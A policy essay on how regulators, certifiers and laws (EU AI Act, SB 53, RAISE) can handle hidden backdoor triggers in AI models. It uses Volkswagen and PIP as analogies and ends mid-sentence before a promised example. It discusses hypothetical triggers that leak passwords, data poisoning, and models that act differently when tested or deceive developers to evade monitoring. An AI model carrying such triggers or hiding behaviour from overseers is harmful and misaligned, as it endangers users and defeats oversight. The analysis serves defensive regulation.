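The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories". These had no fixed thresholds for safeguards, unlike "tracked" categories such as biological and cyber capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that the honeypot result for Astra is only a count from specific tests.

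Anthropic's argument suits hidden triggers best because it can hold even if the model has one. But it requires Anthropic to show that its safeguards limit the harm whatever the model does, including when an attacker chooses when to activate the trigger. Outsiders have checked only part of this, and METR's review of the section on high-stakes settings was limited.

None of the three companies reports how many triggers were planted to test its methods, how many the methods caught, or who planted them. A regulator comparing the companies should ask each one for this information.

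### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. Two of the required subjects are particularly relevant to hidden triggers:

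- How the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders.
- How it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and of the role outside evaluators played.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it wrote, but sets no standard of proof. If a company promises to run three different scans on every model and publish the results, but runs only two, it has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate methods for detecting hidden behaviour" and runs no scans may have complied. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. The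 law does make vague promises public, so a buyer can ask for something better.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard to a company's decision even if the company had followed its own rules. The ban would not have required proof that a model had no hidden trigger, but a company that had ignored the possibility would have had to explain why.

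Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, under the supervision of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, the amended law mainly holds developers to what they wrote in their own frameworks. Both states also have rules on incident reports and false statements, which the section on disclosure covers.

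### Early access for the US government

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The EU's Code suggests a similar period, 20 business days, for an evaluation. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Early access lets officials test a model, but it doesn't by itself set a standard of proof or hold a company to its own framework. If officials can only query the model, they face the same limits as any other black-box tester, however much time they have. To look for triggers properly, they would need the weights, a reference model and training records.

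The government can still pressure a developer in other ways. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls can take a model off the market, but they don't establish what evidence about hidden behaviour would be good enough.

### Should companies set their own tests?

Critics argue that a company that chooses its own tests can choose ones it expects to pass. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Competition strengthens their case, since every extra month of testing gives rivals time to release their own models. The critics also have reason to doubt that supervision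 will make up for self-assessment, because Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism of how quickly the Act is being enforced and how well its enforcement is resourced.

The usual objection to fixed rules is that they would lock in weak methods. A law written in July 2025, when the experts finished the Code, could not have named Microsoft's scanner or AuditBench, because both date from 2026. It might have required more red-teaming, which can't rule out a rare trigger. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that the best ways to assess these models are still evolving. The Code requires developers to use the state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as research advances, without amendment.

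This is a good reason not to write a particular scanner into law, but it doesn't justify letting the company that wants to sell the model decide how good the results have to be. Aviation regulators decide what evidence developers have to produce without telling them how to write each program.

Regulators could let the developer choose its detection method, but require it to report how many triggers the method finds after an independent team plants them in copies of the model. A better method would find more triggers, so the rule wouldn't go out of date when a new scanner appeared. The team would have to keep changing the triggers, because the developer might otherwise tune its method to the kinds it expected.

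The AI Office may not need a new law to try such a test. It could ask developers for the results in a request for information, or run the test itself when it evaluates a model. California's attorney general could enforce the test under SB 53 only if the developer had promised it in its framework.

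## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without a certificate, but a notified body that approves a high-risk system has to issue one. Buyers and courts may then rely on it for years without seeing the evidence behind it. Since the notified body can't rule out a hidden trigger, it should state exactly what it examined and what would end its approval.

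Annex VII of the AI Act requires the certificate to give the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for its validity and the data needed to identify the system. The certifier has to work out the details.

### A sample certificate

Suppose a notified body approves the invented triage assistant, with the safeguards described earlier. It could write:

> This certificate covers only the model file with the hash in Schedule A, run with the software, settings and instructions listed there. The hospitals in Schedule B may use the assistant with the forms listed there, after a nurse has rated the patient. The assistant may raise that rating, up to the hourly cap in Schedule B, but may not lower it. When we examined the assistant, it recognised all 600 emergencies among 30,000 notes drawn at random from the previous year. Scanner X found no trigger in the file. It found 24 of the 30 fixed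 phrases that another team had planted as triggers in copies of the model. We did not see the original developer's training data or search for triggers based on dates, topics or long series of cases. We do not certify that the model has no hidden trigger. This certificate expires 12 months after issue. The provider must tell us before it changes anything in Schedule A or B, and within two working days if it learns of an unexplained failure, a problem with the original model or a gap in its records. We will then decide which checks to repeat. We will suspend this certificate if anyone shows us a working trigger, if the version in use does not match Schedule A, or if the provider withholds evidence, falsifies it or refuses an inspection.

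The product clause makes no exception for minor updates. Microsoft showed that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor, so a small change to the weights can matter as much as a large one. The clause includes the surrounding software because a provider can also put a trigger there.

The conditions on permitted use include the only protection that works even if the model has a trigger. If the hospital removes the cap or lets the assistant rate patients before the nurse does, it is no longer using the system the certifier approved.

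The third clause gives counts because percentages can look more precise than they are. Finding 24 of 30 planted triggers is a detection rate of 80%, but with so few triggers the certifier can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 64%. That lower bound applies only to phrases like the ones in the trial.

Providers may resist the fourth clause because competitors could quote it. But without it, buyers might assume the certifier had looked for every kind of trigger and found none.

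Article 44 of the AI Act lets certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in products. A certificate can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same, because hospitals change their forms, attackers learn how scanners work, and researchers publish better scanners. Most of the scanners available to an assessor today date from 2026, so a four-year certificate could still be valid after the methods behind it are obsolete. The twelve-month term is a judgment, and a certifier might choose a longer one for a system that can do little harm.

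When a certified system changes, the certifier can sometimes reuse earlier checks. If a hospital introduces a new form, the certifier needs a new random sample of notes, but the scan of the weights remains valid. If the provider retrains the model, the certifier has to repeat both. If the provider only converts the file to another format, the certifier can repeat the conversion, scan the result and rerun some of the tests.

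Under Article 44, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects it by a deadline. If one hospital's form sets off an accidental trigger, excluding that form may be enough. A trigger phrase that strangers could type calls for suspension, because anyone who learned it could use it immediately. The hospital also needs a procedure for working without the assistant, or staff will be tempted to keep using it. Suspension works quickly when the provider runs the model on its own servers, but if customers have downloaded the model, somebody has to find every copy.

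### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars had official approval and met the emissions limits in the laboratory, but their software could detect when a car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

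People outside the approval system found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013, using portable equipment. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in a laboratory.

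The measurements didn't reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in the United States for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, after the regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation. An AI certifier should similarly test a provider's fix before lifting a suspension, including with inputs that the provider hasn't seen.

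EU law had prohibited such software since 2007. Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses any parameter, such as temperature or speed, to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The regulation allows narrow exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. In 2020, the EU Court of Justice held that software which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device, and that preventing ordinary wear or clogging doesn't justify one.

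### Which remedies carry over to AI

After the scandal, the EU changed how it approves and checks cars. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to declare how their emission controls normally work, every condition under which the software departs from that, and why. Authorities can also demand access to the software and algorithms they need to examine.

An AI provider could make a similar declaration for the code around its model. It could list every rule that sends a request to a different model, adds an instruction or applies a filter, and state whether any rule treats evaluators' accounts differently. An assessor can read that code and compare it with the declaration.

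The declaration can include conditions that the model learned in training only if the provider has discovered them, such as a mention of a benchmark in the prompt that makes the model cheat less. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their conditions as instructions, which outside researchers later recovered from the cars' software, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way.

A ban on defeat devices has the same difficulty. The EU definition covers a design that senses something "for the purpose of" changing the emission controls. This fits a test detector written by an engineer, but fits poorly when a model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A rule for AI would work better if it covered any substantial difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. The certifier could then refuse a certificate without proving intent.

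From 2017, new types of car also had to pass emissions tests on the road. The AI equivalent is to test a deployed model without notice, through ordinary customer accounts and with realistic tasks. This should help with models that behave better when they detect a test, but it is much less useful for finding a rare trigger. Testing two cars was enough to expose Volkswagen because its cars polluted on almost every ordinary journey. Road tests would probably have missed the problem if the cars had polluted only when the driver tuned the radio to one particular station.

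Since 2020, each EU country has also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. Testing more cars provides more information because cars of the same type can differ through wear or manufacturing faults. The formula doesn't suit AI, because copies of a model file are identical and testing a second copy adds nothing that more tests of the first wouldn't. An inspector in the field needs to check whether the customer is running the certified file with the certified settings. If so, the remaining effort should go into testing new inputs and examining failures in use.

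### How PIP deceived its notified body

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained approval for breast implants filled with one brand of silicone gel but filled many of them with a different gel. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, PIP had used the unapproved gel since October 2002. The notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved the implant's design in March 2004 with a certificate valid for five years, and issued another certificate in 2009. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The implants could rupture early and the gel was an irritant, so health authorities recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution.

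Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong gel. The German courts asked the EU court what the medical device directive required.

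The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records.
- It does have a duty to be alert. If there is evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can stand.
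- Its work is meant to protect the people who use the product. But the directive doesn't give those people a right to compensation, so national law decides whether they can claim.

Several of those who made submissions had argued that notified bodies could choose whether to use their powers to investigate. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but reasoned that their duties would mean nothing if they could ignore evidence of a problem. It also rejected the idea that compulsory liability insurance was enough to give patients a right to claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because the lower court had found no evidence that should have made TÜV suspicious.

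### What the French courts decided

French courts had more evidence, because a criminal investigation had found that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but hadn't falsified the records for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have found the discrepancy.

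A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In another group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to find TÜV liable. It admitted 13,456 claimants but refused 6,205 who had not shown they had the certified implant model.

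TÜV argued that comparing gel purchases with production was complex, because it involved many raw materials and existing stocks, and that it had to do so only if it already had grounds for suspicion. It also argued that the rupture rate of PIP's implants between 2002 and 2007, about 0.04%, was normal for the industry. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation nevertheless upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. PIP had bought no approved gel for a year of production, an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. A single question to the approved supplier would also have exposed it.

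The court overturned part of the award. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, but PIP's fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The question of damages went to a court in Lyon.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), decided the same day, listed further warning signs, including repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. Auditors from TÜV's French subcontractor had played these down, recommended keeping the certificate and grown closer to PIP. The court allowed claims from people outside the EU, because they too had trusted the CE marking, and from women who had suffered anxiety without an implant rupture. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) cites two 2024 French rulings that again held the certifier could be liable for not carrying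 out inspections that might have revealed the defect.

TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), stresses that the criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV too, and that TÜV's role was to check procedures, not finished products. Both points are compatible with the French rulings, since a certifier can be defrauded and still be liable for ignoring signs of the fraud.

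These cases interpreted medical device law, not the AI Act, but an AI certifier should expect courts to ask similar questions. A certifier would be hard to blame for missing a trigger that no available method could find, but much easier to blame if its scanner had produced a suspicious phrase that nobody tried, the hash of the running model didn't match, or the provider had refused a scan without good reason.

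The closest equivalent of comparing gel purchases with production is comparing declared training with computing bills. Suppose a provider declares training runs that would need 10,000 hours of chip time, but its cloud company billed it for 16,000. The other 6,000 hours may have gone on failed experiments or undeclared training, so the certifier should ask for the logs. This check can expose an undeclared training run, but not 250 poisoned documents in a declared dataset, because they would add almost nothing to the bill.

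EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires regular audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones, so an AI certifier should put them in its contract. During a visit, it could record the hash of the running model and copy the training logs before anyone had time to change them.

### Certification in exchange for less liability

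Some American proposals would encourage AI companies to seek certification by reducing their liability for harm their products cause. The best known is California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

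Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies can't be trusted to grade their own work. Under its model, governments set safety goals, competing private bodies check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer to be checked in return for a trusted label and "legal clarity". In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation favoured the early version of the bill because it would manage risks predictably without heavy regulation, but urged caution about who would certify systems.

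The committee's analysis was more critical. It argued that immunity weakens the incentive liability gives companies to be careful, and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and that the bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

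Hidden triggers strengthen the objection. Under that version, a company could have defeated a claim over a trigger even if the certifier had never looked for one. The attorney general could have revoked the certifier's status if a certified model caused significant harm, but revocation would not have compensated anyone.

Lawmakers then weakened the protection in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later version replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have challenged the presumption, but would have needed evidence about the developer's conduct, and the developer holds most of that evidence. A further amendment removed the presumption.

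The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The law doesn't require any company to be audited. It bans payments that depend on an audit's result, and certifiers can lose their status for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

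SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). The state has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose certifiers, so the first certificates may be more than a year away. Other states have done less. Virginia's law only orders a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license certifiers.

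California's final wording is better than either earlier version because it lets a court examine what the audit covered. It doesn't stop developers from shopping for lenient certifiers. A ban on result-based fees prevents a developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer can still hire a less demanding certifier next year. If certificates also reduced liability, the most attractive certifier would be the one that did the least work for the same legal protection. Publishing each certifier's detection rate on planted triggers would at least let buyers and courts compare certifiers.

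### When the defect was outside the examination

Suppose the triage assistant harms a patient because of a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a short phrase that the scanner missed, the certificate is useful evidence that the provider looked for such phrases with a reasonable method. If the trigger is a date, the certificate should give the provider no protection, because the certifier stated that it didn't search for dates. If the provider hid a training run from the certifier, the certificate shouldn't protect the provider at all, and the concealment should count against it.

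Providers could object that this is harsh on a company that paid for the best audit available and was harmed by a trigger nobody could have found. But that company can still argue that the trigger was undiscoverable, using research on what detection methods could do at the time. It can't use the certificate as proof, because the certifier never examined whether the trigger was discoverable. How much the argument helps depends on the rules for manufacturers' liability.

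Limiting the protection to what the certifier examined also means a provider who wants more protection has to pay for more checks. If a certificate covered defects that nobody had looked for, a provider would get the most protection for the least money by asking for a very narrow examination.

The provider should have to show that the certificate covered the version and use that caused the harm. In the French litigation, thousands of women's claims failed because they couldn't show which implant they had. A patient is even less likely to know which version of a model rated them on a particular night. The certificate should therefore require the provider to record the model's hash and settings with every rating, and to keep those records for as long as a patient can sue.

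## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A certificate helps only the people who can read it, and providers keep most of the evidence about their models. EU and US laws make them share some of that evidence before release, at sale and after an incident. None of these laws requires a provider to state how likely its methods are to miss a hidden trigger, and most reporting deadlines start only after a trigger has caused harm.

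### Before release and at sale

The EU's AI Office gets more information than any other regulator, through the Model Reports that developers send it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a report must include any available findings from outside evaluators and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. It must also cover changes that affect how risks can be assessed, for example if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow. But a developer can describe every scan it ran without saying what share of planted triggers those scans would catch.

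A provider of a high-risk system usually sends the authorities no test results before sale. It only has to keep its technical documentation ready in case they ask.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also covers models that a company hasn't released. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

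Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the triage assistant's provider knew that a certain form made the assistant less accurate, it would have to warn the hospital. The hospital could argue that hidden triggers are foreseeable as a category, but the article doesn't expressly require the provider to say that it never searched for date triggers.

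The public sees much less. Developers can remove details from the risk summaries that SB 53 requires them to publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the same rule. A developer could reasonably hide how its scanner works, because attackers could use the details, but it would be harder to justify hiding a result such as the scanner catching only 12 of 30 planted triggers.

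### Deadlines after an incident

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does it cover a trigger that hasn't caused harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
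| Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Not as an incident, but the developer may have to update its Model Report |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceives its developer in certain ways |
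| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk, as in California | Same as SB 53 |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. But in July the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027. The exemption for older systems appears to cover incident reports too. If so, the provider of a recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 wouldn't have to report incidents under Article 73 until it significantly changed the tool's design.

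With a hidden trigger, the reporting period may start long after the harm. Suppose a coding model writes vulnerable code for a bank in March, criminals exploit the flaw in June, and the model's developer learns in September that its model wrote the code. Under the Code of Practice, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learned of its model's involvement in September. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

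The first incident report under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes the harm, the model and the chain of events. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. The AI Office should therefore receive the trigger if the developer has found it.

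Investigators also need the unaltered model. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, a provider must tell the authorities before its own investigation alters a system in a way that might affect later study of the cause. Retraining the model could destroy the evidence, so the provider should first save the weights, settings, surrounding code and relevant inputs. It can switch the system off in the meantime.

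### A trigger found before it causes harm

Suppose a developer discovers that its coding model sends customers' passwords to an unknown address whenever a certain phrase appears. As far as anyone knows, no customer has ever typed the phrase.

The AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. The password trigger has led to none of these. A trigger that made a recruitment tool reject applicants from one town might already have infringed their rights, even if none of them had noticed. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), reporting lets authorities take timely corrective measures when incidents occur, but a report before the first incident would give them more time.

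Article 20 of the AI Act fills some of this gap. If a provider learns that its high-risk system poses an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. If the triage assistant is a medical device, its provider reports patient harm mostly under medical device law, which also covers malfunctions that might lead to serious harm.

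The Code of Practice defines a "near miss" as a situation that could have caused a serious incident but didn't. A developer may have to update its Model Report if a near miss involving the model, or a similar model, seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. The password trigger probably would. But the developer only has to finish the update in a "reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send it.

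California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The password trigger falls outside all four kinds unless the model also hides what it is doing from its developer. The 24-hour rule has the same limit because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

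Lawmakers in both states had considered broader definitions. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. An earlier New York text, published by the New York State Senate, covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a trigger found before it caused harm might have qualified. Both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

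A poisoned dataset or base model can affect several companies. If the first to find a trigger reports it, the regulator can warn the others to search for the same phrase. A duty to report every input that makes a model misbehave would overwhelm regulators, since users constantly find new ways around chatbots' rules. Lawmakers could limit the duty to triggers that could cause serious harm and either were planted or could be set off by ordinary use.

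### "Our model has no backdoors"

No current method can establish that a language model has no backdoor. Several laws could make a company liable for claiming that its model has none, and some of them don't require anyone to have found a backdoor.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The ban might apply to a claim about an agent with access to thousands of companies' systems, but almost certainly not to one about the triage assistant.

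The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could show that it ran every available scan and honestly believed the result. But developers and others have published research explaining that such scans miss triggers, so an unqualified claim would be hard to defend as reasonable. A lie about the developer's own process would be easier to prove, because its records would contradict it. In California, the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, the same as for breaking its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, but gives private individuals no right to sue.

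US advertising law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024, it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming "zero gender or racial bias" without adequate evidence. The FTC could use the same argument against a claim of "no backdoors". It would have to show that the company lacked support for the claim, not that the model had a backdoor.

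EU law on unfair commercial practices lets authorities and courts require a trader to prove the factual claims it makes to consumers, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. A separate directive has a similar rule for advertising to businesses. Providers also risk fines for misleading regulators, and under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) these can apply when a company gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about the AI systems that the Office supervises directly.

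Investors have further rights if a developer's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026. If a company put the sentence in the registration statement for a share offering and it proved false and important to investors, people who bought those shares could sue without showing that the company knew it was false. If the sentence was only on the company's website, they would have to show that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless, and that the sentence caused their losses.

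A company's public claims about its security can lead to a securities fraud case. In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' network management software. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company, and in 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The commission dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

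A developer that writes "we believe our model has no backdoors" could still mislead investors. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. A developer that had tested only the model's outputs, and did not say so, would be leaving out such a fact.

Companies can avoid most of this liability by saying very little. A statement like "We take security seriously" is too vague to be proved false, and securities law doesn't generally punish silence unless the omission makes another statement misleading. Penalties for overstatement therefore work best alongside a duty to publish specific facts.

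### Should the provider publish the trigger?

Publishing the password phrase would let customers block it and search their old records for it, but it would also let anyone steal passwords from customers who hadn't yet blocked it.

Software companies face the same problem with security flaws, and usually handle it through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline for publication, so that the maker cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix.

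This arrangement assumes that the maker can fix the flaw and get the fix to users. A developer may not know how to remove a trigger from the weights. It can block the exact phrase, but partial or corrupted versions may still work. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't update their copies, and may not know who they are.

Customers could use a filter that stores only a hash of the trigger phrase, but this would do little to keep the phrase secret. For a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities, and an attacker with ordinary hardware could try them all. The filter would also miss near matches, because their hashes would differ.

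What the provider publishes, and when, should depend on how the trigger can be set off. If a date or a hospital form can set it off, the provider should publish the details immediately, because the harm will happen without an attacker and users who know about the trigger can avoid it. If the trigger is a phrase that a stranger could type, the provider should first give the regulator the full details. It should then tell deployers which versions are affected, what the trigger makes them do and how to limit the harm, without revealing the phrase. It can publish the phrase once customers have had time to switch versions.

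If the model's weights are public, a warning that identifies the affected files has to be public from the start. The provider can withhold the trigger phrase for a few weeks, but not indefinitely, since some users will never replace their copies and can protect themselves only if they know what to block. The provider should publish the phrase immediately if attackers are already using it.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A trigger in downloadable software could fall under this rule, but only after someone had used it. The AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE don't set a timetable for publishing triggers. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, so users can't rely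 on those reports for a warning.

### When searching creates evidence against the provider

A provider that scans its models may find a trigger in one it has already sold to thousands of customers. A regulator could then use the scan results to help justify a fine, or an injured person could use them in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against scanning, because a provider that never scans has no such record.

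Current AI laws offer companies little reassurance that reporting an incident won't be used against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. California and New York protect the confidentiality of incident reports but don't promise to waive penalties.

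Aviation goes further by waiving some penalties for people and companies that report their own violations. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally not impose a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. A separate FAA programme lets airlines avoid fines if they report a violation before the agency learns of it, stop it immediately and fix the cause.

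EU aviation law requires people to report events that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected, even if no accident has happened. Authorities normally can't take action over an accidental breach they learned about only from the report. This protection doesn't cover deliberate misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk".

Critics of such protection can argue that it shields negligence. Suppose a provider doesn't filter its training data, sells a poisoned model for a year and then reports the trigger. Waiving the fine would reward it for admitting a problem it should have prevented. The provider may also have more to lose from a scandal than from the fine, in which case the protection gives it little extra reason to report.

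But regulators depend heavily on providers to find triggers. An air traffic controller may notice when a pilot flies at the wrong height, while a regulator has almost no chance of guessing a secret phrase. Some protection is therefore worth its cost, if lawmakers limit it in four ways:

- It should cover only fines for failing to find the trigger earlier. Injured people should keep their right to compensation, and the regulator should still be able to restrict the model.
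- The provider has to report within a few days of confirming the trigger. One that finds it in March and keeps selling the model until September should get no protection.
- It shouldn't cover a provider that ignored an obvious warning, such as a suspicious phrase that its own scanner had produced.
- It should protect the report but not the underlying evidence. A US law on patient safety makes a similar distinction, keeping certain safety reports confidential while leaving the patient's original medical records available to a court.

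These limits don't stop a provider from choosing not to look for hidden triggers, so the regulator also has to require scans and treat missing results as a violation.

### A statement of residual risk

Regulators could require every provider to give deployers a short statement of the risk that remains after testing, and to publish it unless secrecy is necessary. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU could include it in the instructions for use. Frontier developers could include it in their Model Reports and in the transparency reports that California and New York require.

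The regulator should decide which facts the statement has to contain. Otherwise, providers could all publish the same sentence about AI being imperfect. Each fact should be specific enough for someone to check, so that the laws on misleading statements apply to it. The following example is for an invented coding assistant:

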